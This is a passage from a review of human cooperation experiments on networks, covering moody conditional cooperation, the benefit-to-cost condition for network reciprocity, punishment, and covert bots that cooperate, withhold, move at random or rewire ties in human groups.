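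The comparison with reshuffled neighbours is less reliable than the comparison between the two networks. The reshuffled rounds always came second, so the students may have begun them with low cooperation partly because of what had happened in the earlier rounds. Also, whenever a student took longer than 20 seconds, the software chose for them, usually repeating their last move. It made about a tenth of the choices this way.

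Suri and Watts asked a narrower question, whether clustering affects contributions to a public good. They compared five networks and had no reshuffled control. If people cooperate when their neighbours do, neighbours who are also linked to each other might reinforce one another's cooperation, so the closed groups of six should have contributed the most. In 23 games of ten rounds each, average contributions declined similarly on every network, and the differences were not significant in any round. However, with only three to eight games per network, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

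In an earlier experiment by Cassar, published in 2007, people cooperated less in one of three networks, which seemed to show that the shape of the network matters. Suri and Watts point out that the gap was about as large in the first 20 rounds as at the end of the 80-round games. They attribute it to chance differences in how the groups started, and say that adding up all 80 rounds made those differences look significant.

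### Moody conditional cooperation

To find out why copying models had failed, Grujić and colleagues looked at how individual students made their choices. More than 70% of the choices matched what a student would have done by copying the highest earner nearby, but about as many matched when the researchers randomly swapped the students' positions in the data. With only two options, many matches would occur by chance. In a questionnaire afterwards, none of the students said they had copied their most successful neighbour.

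The students responded to their neighbours' choices, but how they responded depended on their own last move. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had also cooperated. Those who had just defected rarely switched to cooperation, and were slightly less likely to switch when more of their neighbours had cooperated, perhaps because they preferred to go on exploiting them. Grujić and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation, because the last move works like a mood that carries over into the next round.

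In the second fixed part, 91 of the 169 students were moody conditional cooperators, 69 always or mostly defected whatever their neighbours did, and nine always or mostly cooperated. When neighbours changed every round, conditional cooperators who had just cooperated were less likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. This suggests that their usual response was a form of direct reciprocity, since there is little point in rewarding neighbours who are about to be replaced.

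The high-school students showed the same pattern. From lines fitted to the grid data, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues estimated that students who had just cooperated had a 46% chance of cooperating again if none of their neighbours had cooperated and a 58% chance if all of them had. For students who had just defected, the chance of cooperating fell from 35% to 20% over the same range. The earnings students saw in their neighbourhood did not help predict their next move.

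A model published before these results had predicted that such behaviour would make the network irrelevant. Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, took their numbers from the Madrid grid. In the model, a moody conditional cooperator who has just cooperated does so again with probability 0.38 + 0.62c, where c is the share of neighbours who cooperated. After defecting, the player cooperates with probability 0.15 − 0.10c. If everyone follows this rule and meets others at random, the share of cooperators x changes from one round to the next as

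$$x_{t+1} = (0.38 + 0.62\,x_t)\,x_t + (0.15 - 0.10\,x_t)(1 - x_t).$$

Suppose 60% of people cooperate at first. About 75% of the cooperators continue, but only 9% of the defectors switch to cooperation, so 49% cooperate in the next round. The rate then falls to 38% and 31%, and eventually settles at about 21%.

The full model also includes some players who nearly always cooperate and others who nearly always defect. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 players on a grid, on a random network and on a hub-dominated network. Cooperation settled at the same level on all three, and that level matched the formula for a population without a network. The network did affect how earnings were spread among the players.

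In the copying models, a cluster of cooperators grows when defectors at its edge copy members who earn more. Moody conditional cooperators ignore earnings, and a defector beside a cluster is, if anything, less likely than other defectors to start cooperating. The cluster can therefore lose members at its edge, but its members' higher earnings do not lead neighbouring defectors to join.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues acknowledge an important limit to this argument. The rule comes from students who played with one set of payoffs, and the probabilities in the model don't depend on the payoffs. If people became more willing to keep cooperating when cooperation paid better, the model could not predict it.

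### Why cooperation declines over the rounds

Moody conditional cooperation explains the fast early drop in these experiments, because people stop cooperating more easily than they start again. But if the share of each type of player stays fixed, it does not explain the slow decline that followed among the high-school students. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that the number of students who rarely or never cooperated kept growing, and suggest that some conditional cooperators stopped cooperating permanently.

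The Madrid data provide little support for that idea. Grujić and colleagues found that students who had just cooperated were as likely to cooperate again in the last 20 rounds as in the first 20. The only clear change came in the first fixed part, where students who had defected became less likely to return to cooperation.

Another possible explanation is that people learn over time that defecting pays. In that case, experienced players should contribute less from the start. But in Suri and Watts's panel, people who had played as many as 40 games contributed about as much on average as newcomers. Cooperation in Madrid also partly recovered when fixed ties returned, which suggests that people were responding to their current situation. It began at 32% instead of more than 50%, however, so earlier disappointment probably had some lasting effect.

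### Cooperation that lasted

Rand and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had failed because their payoffs were too low for the number of neighbours. Under Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule, selection favours cooperation only if the ratio of benefit to cost (b/c) is greater than the number of neighbours (k), so Rand and colleagues varied both. They placed people on a ring, with one, two or three neighbours on each side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour, and each person made one choice for all of them. After each round, players saw what every neighbour had chosen and earned.

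In the first experiment, 109 people from a Yale University subject pool played 50 rounds in groups of about eight. Each person had two neighbours, and the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 6. Cooperation stayed high in the seven groups with fixed positions and declined in the six groups where the software reshuffled everyone. Over the second half of the game, people in the fixed groups cooperated significantly more.

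The second experiment was much larger, with 1,163 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Both b/c and k could be 2, 4 or 6, and Rand and colleagues ran four groups of about 24 people for each of the nine combinations. In the three combinations where b/c was greater than k, cooperation dropped a little at first and then levelled off for the second half of the 15 rounds. In the other groups it kept falling. In the final round, people cooperated significantly more where b/c exceeded k than where the two were equal. Groups where they were equal cooperated no more than groups where b/c was smaller.

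Cooperators also formed clusters only when b/c was greater than k. Defectors earned clearly more than cooperators in groups where b/c was k or less, but the difference was not significant where b/c exceeded k. When neighbours were reshuffled, cooperation again declined, even where b/c exceeded k. A larger benefit might encourage people to cooperate on any network, so Rand and colleagues also adjusted for b/c itself. Whether b/c exceeded k still made a difference, although the evidence on final cooperation became weaker.

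People's choices changed with the payoffs, which the model of moody conditional cooperation could not represent. Cooperators whose neighbours had all cooperated still switched to defection 14.1% of the time when b/c was no greater than k, but only 5.1% of the time when b/c was greater than k. These unprovoked defections break up clusters from the inside. With random switching at a rate of 5.1%, the theory requires b/c to be above 3.35 for two neighbours and above 4.99 for four. All three successful combinations meet this stricter condition.

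### How well the condition fits all the experiments

The game on the Spanish grids is not a donation game, so it has no b and c to compare with k. Rand and colleagues use a more general ratio,

$$Q^{*} = \frac{P + S - R - T}{R + S - P - T},$$

which equals b/c in a donation game. With payoffs of 7, 10 and 0, it is (−17)/(−3), or about 5.67. This makes it possible to compare the studies directly:

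| Experiment | b/c or Q* | Neighbours (k) | Ratio above k? | Cooperation with fixed ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grujić and colleagues, grid | 5.67 | 8 | No | Fell to a low level, near 20% |
| Suri and Watts, five networks | 2.67 | 5 | No | Declined |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 5.67 | 4 | Yes | Fell to about 30% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, hubs | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | Yes | Fell to about 30% |
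| Rand and colleagues, three combinations | 4 or 6 | 2 or 4 | Yes | Levelled off |
| Rand and colleagues, six combinations | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | No | Kept falling |

The condition accounts for the Madrid grid and for Suri and Watts's networks, but not for the largest experiment. Rand and colleagues object that this experiment had only one group on each network and that high-school students may have experimented more than older participants. The objection about numbers is only partly convincing. A defection can influence people at most one tie further away each round, so distant parts of a 25 by 25 grid could not have affected each other during the early drop in cooperation. The grid therefore provides more than one independent observation of that drop, though far fewer than 625. There are also negative results from multiple groups. The 2012 analysis by Grujić and colleagues covered 15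 groups on fixed grids and ten with changing neighbours, and concluded that the way people update their choices does not promote cooperation.

One other earlier experiment met the condition without producing stable cooperation. Kirchkamp and Nagel used a b/c of 5 with four neighbours, but didn't tell participants the payoff rules, which they had to work out from each round's results. Rand and colleagues suggest that this led to so much trial and error that clusters could not survive.

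Even where the rule predicts the outcome correctly, people may not behave as they do in its model. Rand and colleagues suggest that participants who see their neighbours' earnings may copy the successful ones, but the Spanish students saw those earnings too and apparently ignored them. Rand and colleagues also offer the simpler explanation that people keep cooperating as long as they are no worse off than if everyone defected. When b/c is greater than k, one cooperating neighbour is enough. For example, if Ana had two neighbours and b/c were 6, she would pay 20 points to cooperate and receive 60 from a single cooperator.

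The break-even explanation also fits the Spanish experiments poorly. With payoffs of 7, 10 and 0, cooperators can never earn less than they would if everyone defected, however few of their neighbours cooperate. The explanation therefore predicts that they would keep cooperating, but most stopped. Dercole and colleagues' account, in which people value their future dealings with a neighbour, also predicts more cooperation when benefits are high and neighbours few. The ring experiments support none of these explanations as firmly as they support the practical conclusion that fixed ties can sustain cooperation among people with a few neighbours if cooperators give up little compared with the help they provide.

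### Punishment on a ring

*Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments* (Li, Jusup and colleagues) also found that fixed ties raised cooperation, even though b/c only equalled k. The experiment recruited 225 students at two Chinese universities, who each played 50 rounds with two neighbours (k = 2). Cooperating cost a player 1 point and gave the neighbour 3, while defecting gained the player 1 point and took 1 from the neighbour. Switching from defection to cooperation therefore cost 2 points and made the neighbour 4 points better off, so b/c was 2.

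The median student cooperated in 4% of rounds when opponents changed every round and in 38% on a fixed ring, where cooperation rose slightly after the first ten rounds. With four neighbours, the median was 9%. Li and colleagues say their result confirms the work of Rand and colleagues, and the effect of having more neighbours does agree with it. But Rand and colleagues use a ring with b/c = 2 and two neighbours as an example of cooperation decaying. The difference may be because defecting actively harmed the neighbour in the Chinese experiment, or because that experiment had only two sessions in each condition. Either way, the results cast doubt on a sharp boundary at b/c = k.

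In a third condition, students on the ring could also punish a neighbour, giving up 1 point to deduct 4 from the neighbour. Theorists had expected punishment to strengthen the effect of fixed ties. The median cooperation rate was 37%, practically the same as without punishment, but cooperation declined slightly over the rounds instead of rising. Cooperators were also less clustered. The median payoff per round dropped from 1.52 points to 0.58, about what students had earned with changing opponents.

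Li and colleagues suggest that punishment is an ambiguous signal, because the punished player may take it as an attack rather than a request to cooperate. It may also discourage players who lose much of their earnings in a few rounds. The experiment did not test these explanations directly. The design may also have contributed, because players punished instead of cooperating or defecting, so a student who punished a defector could not cooperate in that round. In many other punishment experiments, people first contribute and then decide separately whom to punish.

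### From neighbours to a good that everyone shares

In most of these games, players cannot withhold help from one defector without hurting their other neighbours. The problem is worse when a whole population shares a good, such as a stable climate, because withdrawing a contribution hurts all the other contributors and hardly affects any one free rider.

In *Think global, act local*, Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues gave people a more precise way to respond. Their first experiment had 646 participants in 16 groups of 17 to 60 people, averaging 39. In each of the 20 rounds, everyone received 20 units and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally among the group. In a group of 39, a contributor got back only about 0.05 units for each unit contributed, so a selfish player would give nothing.

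After contributing to a common pool, people played a separate Prisoner's Dilemma with each of their two neighbours on a ring. A player could pay 6 units to give a neighbour 18, and could cooperate with one neighbour while defecting against the other. Before choosing, players in half of the groups saw how much each neighbour had just contributed. Players in the other half, the control groups, did not see this, so they could not reward or punish neighbours for their contributions.

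That difference in information had a large effect on the common pool. People who could see their neighbours' contributions gave an average of 14.5 units over the whole game, with no significant decline. People in the control groups gave 8.8 on average, and their contributions fell by about a third of a unit each round. Yet cooperation between neighbours was about the same in both conditions, at 58% where contributions were visible and 61% where they were not. People in the control groups were thus still reciprocating with their neighbours while their contributions to the pool fell. Local reciprocity supported contributions to the pool only when people could base their help for a neighbour on what that neighbour had contributed.

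Where contributions were visible, people considered both how a neighbour had acted in the last pairwise game and how much the neighbour had contributed to the pool. Hauser and colleagues estimated that the chance of cooperating was about 85% with a neighbour who had cooperated and had contributed at least as much as oneself. It was 59% if the neighbour had cooperated but contributed less, and 23% if the neighbour had done neither. Compared with the control groups, people mainly withheld help from those who gave less than they did, and did not cooperate significantly more with generous contributors.

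Low contributors raised their next contribution by about two units if both neighbours defected against them, but a defection by only one neighbour had no detectable effect. Cooperation from neighbours helped keep high contributors from cutting back. In the control groups, contributions did not respond to the neighbours' choices in this way.

Two ties per person can be enough because the value of these local relationships doesn't depend on the size of the group. Mutual cooperation with both neighbours is worth 24 units a round, while someone in a group of 39 saves about 19 units by contributing nothing instead of everything. A free rider who lost both relationships would therefore lose more than they saved. No one has to keep track of the whole group, since every member has two neighbours who can see what they contribute. In the groups with visible contributions, final contributions showed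 no relationship to group size, although there were only eight such groups.

In practice, people withheld help too rarely for the immediate loss to outweigh the gain from free riding. On average they cooperated with about 65% of neighbours who had contributed at least as much as they had and 41% of those who had contributed less. A player who contributed less than both neighbours therefore lost roughly 9 units a round, well below the 19 units saved by giving nothing. Players may have contributed anyway because they were thinking about later rounds or because they wanted others to see them as cooperators. Hauser and colleagues favour the second explanation, which fits the fact that contributions were already 1.5 units higher in the first round, before any neighbour could have withheld help.

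The second experiment used a common pool for 1,000 people, with 500 in each condition, and gave each player only one partner. Cooperating with the partner now cost 12 units and gave 36. People in the control condition saw the contribution of a stranger they did not play with, so simply seeing another person contribute could not explain a difference between the conditions. Contributions again held steady over ten rounds when partners could see each other's contributions and declined when they could not.

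The effect was much smaller this time, about 1.5 units out of 20 compared with 5.7 in the first experiment. The 1,000 people also never formed a connected network. They played in batches of four at different times and learned what the pool had earned them only after the study. Partners who could see each other's contributions had no ties to other pairs, so each pair had to keep up its contributions without influence from the rest of the group.

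## Does a bot's own conduct change the people around it?

In the model by Fu and colleagues, bots that always cooperate don't affect whether cooperation can spread. But the players in that model respond only to earnings, while people in experiments respond mainly to what their neighbours do, so a bot that keeps cooperating might influence them by example. Experimenters have tested this with bots that can do nothing except play the game.

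### Bots that give everything or nothing

Suri and Watts ran 30 public goods games with four covert bots among 20 people. In 13 games the bots contributed all 10 of their points in every round, and in the other 17 they contributed nothing. On four of the five networks, Suri and Watts placed the bots so that each person was next to exactly one, and on the fifth, a random network, they came close to this.

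On every network, people contributed more than in the all-human games when the bots gave everything, and less when the bots gave nothing. The experimenters set the bots' contributions in advance, so the bots must have influenced the people rather than the reverse. In an all-human game, when two people contribute similar amounts, either may be following the other, or both may be reacting to a third person. The players couldn't see what their neighbours earned, so they weren't just copying whoever earned the most.

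Suri and Watts also measured how many extra points people and bots each gave, compared with the all-human games. For every extra point from the bots, people gave an extra 1.38 on a ring of loosely joined groups, 1.09 and 1.04 on the two more clustered networks, 1.00 on the random network, and 0.80 on a version of the ring with a few ties rearranged at random. They count four of the five as cost-effective, including the random network, where people only matched what the bots had added. They suggest that an outside body could get the same effect by paying a few people to cooperate.

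Because the four bots had 20 human neighbours between them, a ratio of 1 means a person gave a fifth of a point more for every extra point from the bot next to them. If people would otherwise give 4 points each, a bot that gives 10 adds 6 points, and each of its five neighbours adds about 1.2.

The bots had about as much effect in the closed groups of six as on the random network, so clustering did not strengthen it. Two linked people with the same bot as a neighbour did give more similar amounts than two people without a tie, but both gave more beside a generous bot and less beside one that gave nothing. These opposite shifts may explain why clustering made no difference to average contributions in the all-human games.

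In 20 further games, Suri and Watts kept four fully contributing bots but placed them in two adjacent pairs, so that some people had two bots as neighbours and others had none. People with two bots gave more than people with none, but less than people with one bot had given in the earlier games. Suri and Watts conclude that people want to see others contribute before they contribute themselves, but that very generous neighbours tempt them to free ride. People with one bot and people with two had played in different weeks, so a general decline in generosity could also have explained the difference between them. To check for this, Suri and Watts ran more all-human games, and contributions were slightly higher than before. They advise spreading a few cooperative bots widely, so that as many people as possible have one as a neighbour.

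The bots had no visible influence beyond their own neighbours. People two steps away from the bots gave slightly less than people in the same positions in all-human games, even though the neighbours in between were giving more. But if a neighbour's contribution rises by 1.2 points and people respond to it at the same rate of one fifth, the next person adds only about a quarter of a point, an effect that could easily go undetected in twenty games. The experiment is therefore evidence against a strong chain reaction but can't rule out a weak one.

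In 2010, Fowler and Christakis reported that cooperation spreads through three degrees of separation. Suri and Watts point out that this analysis used games in which players joined a new group every round. Distance in such a network partly measures how much time has passed, so the result may show that generosity persists for a few rounds, not that it spreads along fixed ties.

### Groups where bots made little difference

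The review by Tsvetkova and colleagues cites three other experiments in which bots that only played the game did little for the group as a whole. In one, Shirado and Christakis found that neither always-cooperating nor tit-for-tat bots raised cooperation, whereas bots that also intervened in people's ties did.

In *Naive learning and cooperation in network experiments*, Kirchkamp and Nagel compared repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in neighbourhoods of different sizes and structures. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, participants knew that some players were artificial but not which ones. The bots' direct neighbours cooperated slightly more, but cooperation in the network as a whole did not rise significantly. This agrees with Suri and Watts's finding that a cooperative bot's influence fades quickly with distance.

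*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) uses a game in which six players try to avert a shared loss. Each player starts with 40 units and gives 0, 2 or 4 of them in each of ten rounds. If the group gives at least 120 units in total, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it. When everyone gives 2 units a round, the group just reaches the target and each player keeps 20. A player who gives nothing while the others make up the difference keeps all 40.

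Groups of three people and three bots reached the target about as often as all-human groups (11 of 16, or 69%, compared with 8 of 12, or 67%). The bots were more flexible than Suri and Watts's. Other participants had set them up to play in their place, choosing how much a bot should give depending on whether the rest of the group had just given more or less than some threshold. Seven of the eight groups made up of six such bots reached the target. Fernández Domingos and colleagues took the bots for the mixed groups from these seven, hoping they would encourage people to contribute.

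These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. If one more all-human group had succeeded, the all-human rate would have been 75%, higher than the mixed rate. People in successful mixed groups gave the maximum of 4 units more often than people in successful all-human groups did, but they also more often gave nothing. Comparing only the groups that succeeded can't show that the bots caused either difference.

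Participants in this experiment knew that bots were present but not which players they were, and most could not tell afterwards, although Tsvetkova and colleagues describe the bots as identifiable. People were often wrong about who had contributed more. In the groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people thought the humans had, when the bots had given slightly more. In the successful groups, about half thought so, although the bots had given about 8% more.

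From these studies, Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that covert, always-cooperating bots can raise cooperation if they are well spread out, or central in hub-dominated networks. The support for spreading them out comes mainly from Suri and Watts, and the support for central positions comes from computer simulations. The experiments also differ in ways that could explain the mixed results. In a public goods game, a person can respond to a generous neighbour by giving one point more, while in a Prisoner's Dilemma they can only respond by switching from defecting to cooperating. None of these studies tested whether this difference matters.

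### Sharing in a chain of five

A bot's position can matter more than its generosity when people compete for partners. In *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, Shirado, Hou and Jung (2023) arranged five players in a row, so the two at the ends had one neighbour each and the other three had two. Every round, each player received 30 units and decided how many to give to each neighbour. Players lost any units they didn't give away and earned money only from what their neighbours gave them.

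The giver therefore loses nothing by giving, so this is not a social dilemma in the usual sense. But a unit given to one neighbour can't go to the other, and people who want a neighbour's full 30 units have to compete for them.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla, Dan and Eva sit in a row in that order, and each looks for one partner to exchange everything with. Ana can only pair with Ben, and Eva only with Dan. Ben and Dan each choose one of their two neighbours at random. Carla approaches Ben and Dan in random order and pairs with the first who has chosen her.

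Carla is left out only if Ben has chosen Ana and Dan has chosen Eva. The chance of that is 1/2 × 1/2, so she finds a partner with probability 0.75. Ana gets Ben if he chooses her, which has a probability of 1/2. She also gets him if both Ben and Dan choose Carla and Carla pairs with Dan, which leaves Ben free. That adds 1/4 × 1/2, so Ana's chance is

$$\frac12 + \frac14\cdot\frac12 = 0.625 .$$

Ben always finds a partner, because Ana is available whenever Carla is not. By symmetry, Dan's chance is also 1 and Eva's is 0.625. So Ben and Dan have the most bargaining power, even though Carla sits in the middle.

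If Carla stops exchanging, two separate pairs remain. Ben, like Ana, then has only one possible partner, so neither can threaten to go elsewhere. All four remaining people are certain of a partner, and their bargaining power is equal. If Ben drops out instead, Ana has no partner, while Carla and Eva compete for Dan, each with a 1/2 chance of exchanging with him. A bot that never gives anything should have much the same effect as an empty position once its neighbours have stopped giving to it.

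To test this, Shirado, Hou and Jung recruited 496 people for 120 sessions of ten rounds. In 16 sessions, all five players were people. In the other 104, a covert bot replaced one person at the centre, at an end, or in an inner position like Ben's. "Stingy" bots gave nothing. "Reciprocal" bots gave away all 30 units every round, dividing them in proportion to what each neighbour had given in the previous round. Afterwards, people rated how much they agreed with five statements, such as that they were satisfied with how the game went. Their answers were averaged to give a satisfaction score from −3 to 3.

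Stingy bots raised satisfaction when placed at the centre and lowered it when placed in an inner position, as predicted. The table shows these results and the one significant effect of reciprocal bots. For a fair comparison, the scores for all-human groups leave out or give less weight to people in the position the bot occupied in the mixed groups.

| Bot | Position | Satisfaction, people only | Satisfaction, with bot | One-sided p |
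|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stingy | Centre | 0.59 | 1.10 | 0.044 |
| Stingy | Inner | 0.35 | −0.16 | 0.049 |
| Reciprocal | Inner | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.049 |

All three results only just pass the usual 5% threshold, and only because the tests are one-sided, meaning they test for a change in one direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p values, to between 0.09 and 0.10. Shirado, Hou and Jung registered their predictions in advance, which makes one-sided tests reasonable. But they also predicted that reciprocal bots would make no significant improvement anywhere, and the result that contradicts this is about as strong statistically as the two that support their theory.

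There is better evidence that a stingy bot at the centre made people's experiences more equal. Average satisfaction rose from −0.43 to 1.36 among people at the ends (p < 0.001) and fell from 1.62 to 0.81 among those in the inner positions, who had lost their advantage. Their score was still above zero, and this was the only condition in which people in every position were satisfied on average.

With the stingy bot at the centre, people earned an average of 207 units over the game, compared with 223 for people in the same four positions in all-human groups. The difference was not significant. It was much smaller than the 75 units per person that the bot could have given away, because people gave more to each other. When the stingy bot was in one of the other positions, people earned clearly less.

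Reciprocity helps explain this. People usually returned about as much as a neighbour had given them, but only up to about 20 units. If Ben receives 20 units from each neighbour, he can't return 20 to both because he has only 30. If one neighbour is a stingy bot, he soon stops giving to it and then has enough to return Ana's 20 units.

The rise in average satisfaction leaves out the person who would have sat at the centre. Four people do well when nobody competes with them from the middle of the chain, but this doesn't mean that five people would be better off if one of them were excluded. The effect also depends on the network's layout. A larger network with many routes between people may have no single position where an inactive bot separates everyone into equal pairs.

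Reciprocal bots added little to people's earnings, although the bots never wasted a unit. People failed to give away 23.5% of their units in all-human groups, 29.1% with a reciprocal bot at the centre, and 32.9% with one in an inner position. They gave less when a bot gave reliably, as did people with two generous bots beside them in Suri and Watts's games, and this cancelled out much of the bot's generosity. Satisfaction may have risen with a reciprocal bot in an inner position because it divided its units more fairly between its neighbours than people in that position did.

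In a separate test with 128 people in 32 groups, Shirado, Hou and Jung labelled the bots. Neither earnings nor satisfaction differed significantly from those in groups with covert bots. With so few groups, the test could have missed a moderate difference, but satisfaction with the stingy bot was almost the same whether it was covert (1.10) or labelled (1.05).

### Random moves in a colouring task

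The clearest group-wide effect of a bot's own play comes from a coordination game rather than a social dilemma. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people for 230 groups. Each group occupied a hub-dominated network of 20 positions. Players chose green, orange or purple, could change colour at any time, and saw only their neighbours' colours. The task was for everyone to have a different colour from all of their neighbours. Each group had five minutes, and everyone's bonus fell the longer the group took.

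Groups often get stuck because each player tries to reduce the clashes in their own neighbourhood. To get unstuck, someone has to make a move that doesn't seem to help them. Suppose Ana and Ben are neighbours and both are green, and each also has one orange and one purple neighbour. Both will clash with a neighbour whatever colour they pick, so neither has a reason to change. But if Ana switches to orange anyway, her orange neighbour may be free to turn purple, and the conflict disappears.

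Shirado and Christakis replaced three people in a group with covert bots. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose a colour. It chose at random 0%, 10% or 30% of the time, and otherwise picked the colour least common among its neighbours. The bots occupied the positions with the most ties, those with the fewest, or random ones. Each of the nine combinations of randomness and position had 20 groups, and another 30 groups contained only people.

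The all-human groups took a median of 232.4 seconds, and 20 of the 30 finished in time. When bots that chose at random 10% of the time held the best-connected positions, the median fell 55.6% to 103.1 seconds, and 17 of 20 groups finished. These bots helped most in networks with few possible solutions. They helped about as much as fixing the colours of three well-connected players to match a known solution, although the bots knew only their neighbours' colours.

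None of the other eight combinations differed significantly from the all-human groups. *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, the paper's supplement, reports an even lower median time, 70.6 seconds, for groups whose bots held the least connected positions and chose at random 30% of the time. But six of those 20 groups never finished, and the overall difference from all-human groups could easily be due to chance.

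With nine comparisons, one may look significant by luck. A strict correction multiplies each p value by nine, which raises the p value for the successful bots from 0.015 to 0.135. In an analysis that accounts for how hard each network was to colour, it rises from 0.005 to 0.045. The evidence is therefore fairly good, but less decisive than the halved time suggests.

Unlike the bots in Suri and Watts's games, the successful colouring bots seem to have changed how people played with each other. Central bots that never chose at random made people less likely to try a clashing colour, and conflicts that no single player could resolve lasted longer. When the bots chose at random 10% of the time, people in central positions experimented more, people at the edges experimented less, and these conflicts ended sooner, even between people with no tie to a bot. At 30%, people across the whole network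 became erratic. The more randomly the bots behaved, the less satisfied players were with their neighbours, even though the group did best with some randomness.

Shirado and Christakis say that the bots were just as helpful when people knew which players were bots. A further 20 groups with labelled bots took 153.4 seconds to reach a solution, compared with 103.1 seconds for groups with unlabelled bots. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test of this size can't show that labelling had no effect, and the slower time suggests that it may have made the bots less helpful.

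### Why success at colouring does not carry over

The players in the colouring game all wanted the same outcome, because everyone's bonus shrank until the last clash was gone. Their obstacle was finding the solution, whereas in a social dilemma the obstacle is that individuals can gain by defecting.

Influence also travels further in a coordination task than in a public goods game. Suri and Watts explain that if one player's move creates a conflict with a neighbour, the neighbour has a clear reason to respond, and that response may force the next player to change too. But if Ana starts contributing to a public good, her neighbour Ben earns more by carrying on as before. This could be why the colouring bots affected people they had no tie to, while the contributing bots had no detectable effect beyond their own neighbours.

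The advice about where to place bots is also hard to transfer. The colouring bots worked best in the positions with the most ties, while Suri and Watts recommend spreading cooperative bots widely. But every player in their public goods games had five neighbours, so they could not test whether a cooperative bot would do better on a hub.

Random moves would probably do harm in a social dilemma. In a colouring game, a clashing colour delays the group a little, and the players around it can adjust. But a random defection gives conditional cooperators a reason to stop cooperating, and in the Spanish experiments people who had stopped seldom started again. A colouring game also ends as soon as the group finds a solution, whereas in a social dilemma even a fully cooperative group has to play another round, in which each member can still gain by defecting.

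## Can bots raise cooperation by changing who is connected to whom?

When people can change their connections, they can cut ties with a defector without hurting the neighbours who cooperate. Experiments without bots show that this can sustain cooperation if people can change ties often enough. Bots can give people more chances to change ties, and can select which ties those chances apply to.

### How often people need to change their ties

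*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) reports the experiment that Jordan and colleagues later reanalysed. Nearly 800 people played in groups of about 20. Cooperation stayed high when 30% of pairs could change their tie after each round. It declined when only 10% could, when ties were fixed, and when the software reshuffled everyone's neighbours.

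People mostly cut ties with defectors and formed ties with cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate. Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011) reports that defectors were twice as likely to start cooperating after others had shunned them. They may have been responding to the shunning, but a player who loses ties also pays less to cooperate, so we can't tell from this comparison why they changed. Jordan and colleagues found that when ties changed quickly, defectors were fairly likely to start cooperating even if few of their neighbours did, and suggest that they may have hoped to attract new partners.

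*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (Shirado, Fu and colleagues, 2013) used the same payoffs but tested nine rewiring rates, from 0% to 100% of pairs per round, with ten groups at each rate and 1,529 people in all. Over 15 rounds, cooperation held up best at 70% and declined visibly at 0%, 30% and 100%.

A rate of 30% had been enough in the 2011 experiment. The length of the games may explain the difference. The 2011 games had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, so they lasted five rounds on average, and a slow decline would have been harder to see. Shirado and colleagues attach little importance to the exact position of the peak, and more to the finding that cooperation was lower at both extremes.

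When ties rarely change, people start with few neighbours and accept almost any new one, including defectors. Cooperators then gain defecting neighbours faster than they can drop them. When ties change very often, defectors dropped by cooperators soon connect to cooperators again. Cooperators cut ties with defectors faster than new ones formed only when the rate of change was between 70% and 90%.

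Defectors could return so easily because a player could form a tie without the other player's consent. Shirado and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment in which both players had to agree to a new tie, and cooperation kept rising as the rewiring rate increased. That experiment had only 108 participants, who could take part repeatedly, so consent may not be the only reason for the difference. Moderate rewiring may also have other benefits. In *Intermediate Levels of Network Fluidity Amplify Economic Growth and Mitigate Economic Inequality*, Nishi, Shirado and Christakis (2015) gave all players the same starting wealth and found more growth and less inequality at intermediate rewiring rates.

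Shirado and colleagues also estimated how people responded to their neighbours. If m is the share of a player's neighbours who have just cooperated, the chances of changing behaviour are

$$P(\text{cooperator defects}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2.06-4.94m)}}, \qquad P(\text{defector cooperates}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(-2.15+2.50m)}} .$$

A cooperator has an 89% chance of defecting next if no neighbours cooperate, 40% if half do and 5% if all do. A defector's chance of cooperating next is 10%, 29% and 59% in the same three cases. A cooperator surrounded by defectors is therefore more likely to switch than a defector surrounded by cooperators. A cooperator is more likely than not to defect when fewer than 41.7% of neighbours cooperate, while a defector is more likely than not to cooperate only when more than 86% do.

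These defectors at least responded to cooperative neighbours, unlike the Spanish students, who became slightly less likely to switch to cooperating. Jordan and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiments discouraged switching by showing people how much their neighbours earned, which let defectors see that defecting paid. Players in the experiments with changeable ties did not see their neighbours' earnings.

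### Bots that offer to make or break ties

Shirado and Christakis tested whether bots could use these responses to raise cooperation in their 30-round game, in which a cooperator pays 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents. They ran eight groups of 16 people in each of eight conditions. After each round, the software picked 5% of all pairs of people, about six pairs, and let one member of each pair make or break the tie. Before deciding, that person saw what the other had just done.

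In six of the conditions, the group included 16 bots. Each bot had a single tie, to a different person, so everyone started with one bot neighbour. Together the bots had about as many ties as three people. The bots were covert in five of these conditions. All except the tit-for-tat bots cooperated in every round.

In three of the covert conditions, each bot also offered its human neighbour an extra chance to change a tie with another person. These offers raised the share of pairs that could change their tie from 5% to 16% per round. The three conditions differed only in which ties the bots chose:

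| Condition | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Offers to make or break a tie with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Offers to link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Offers to drop a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

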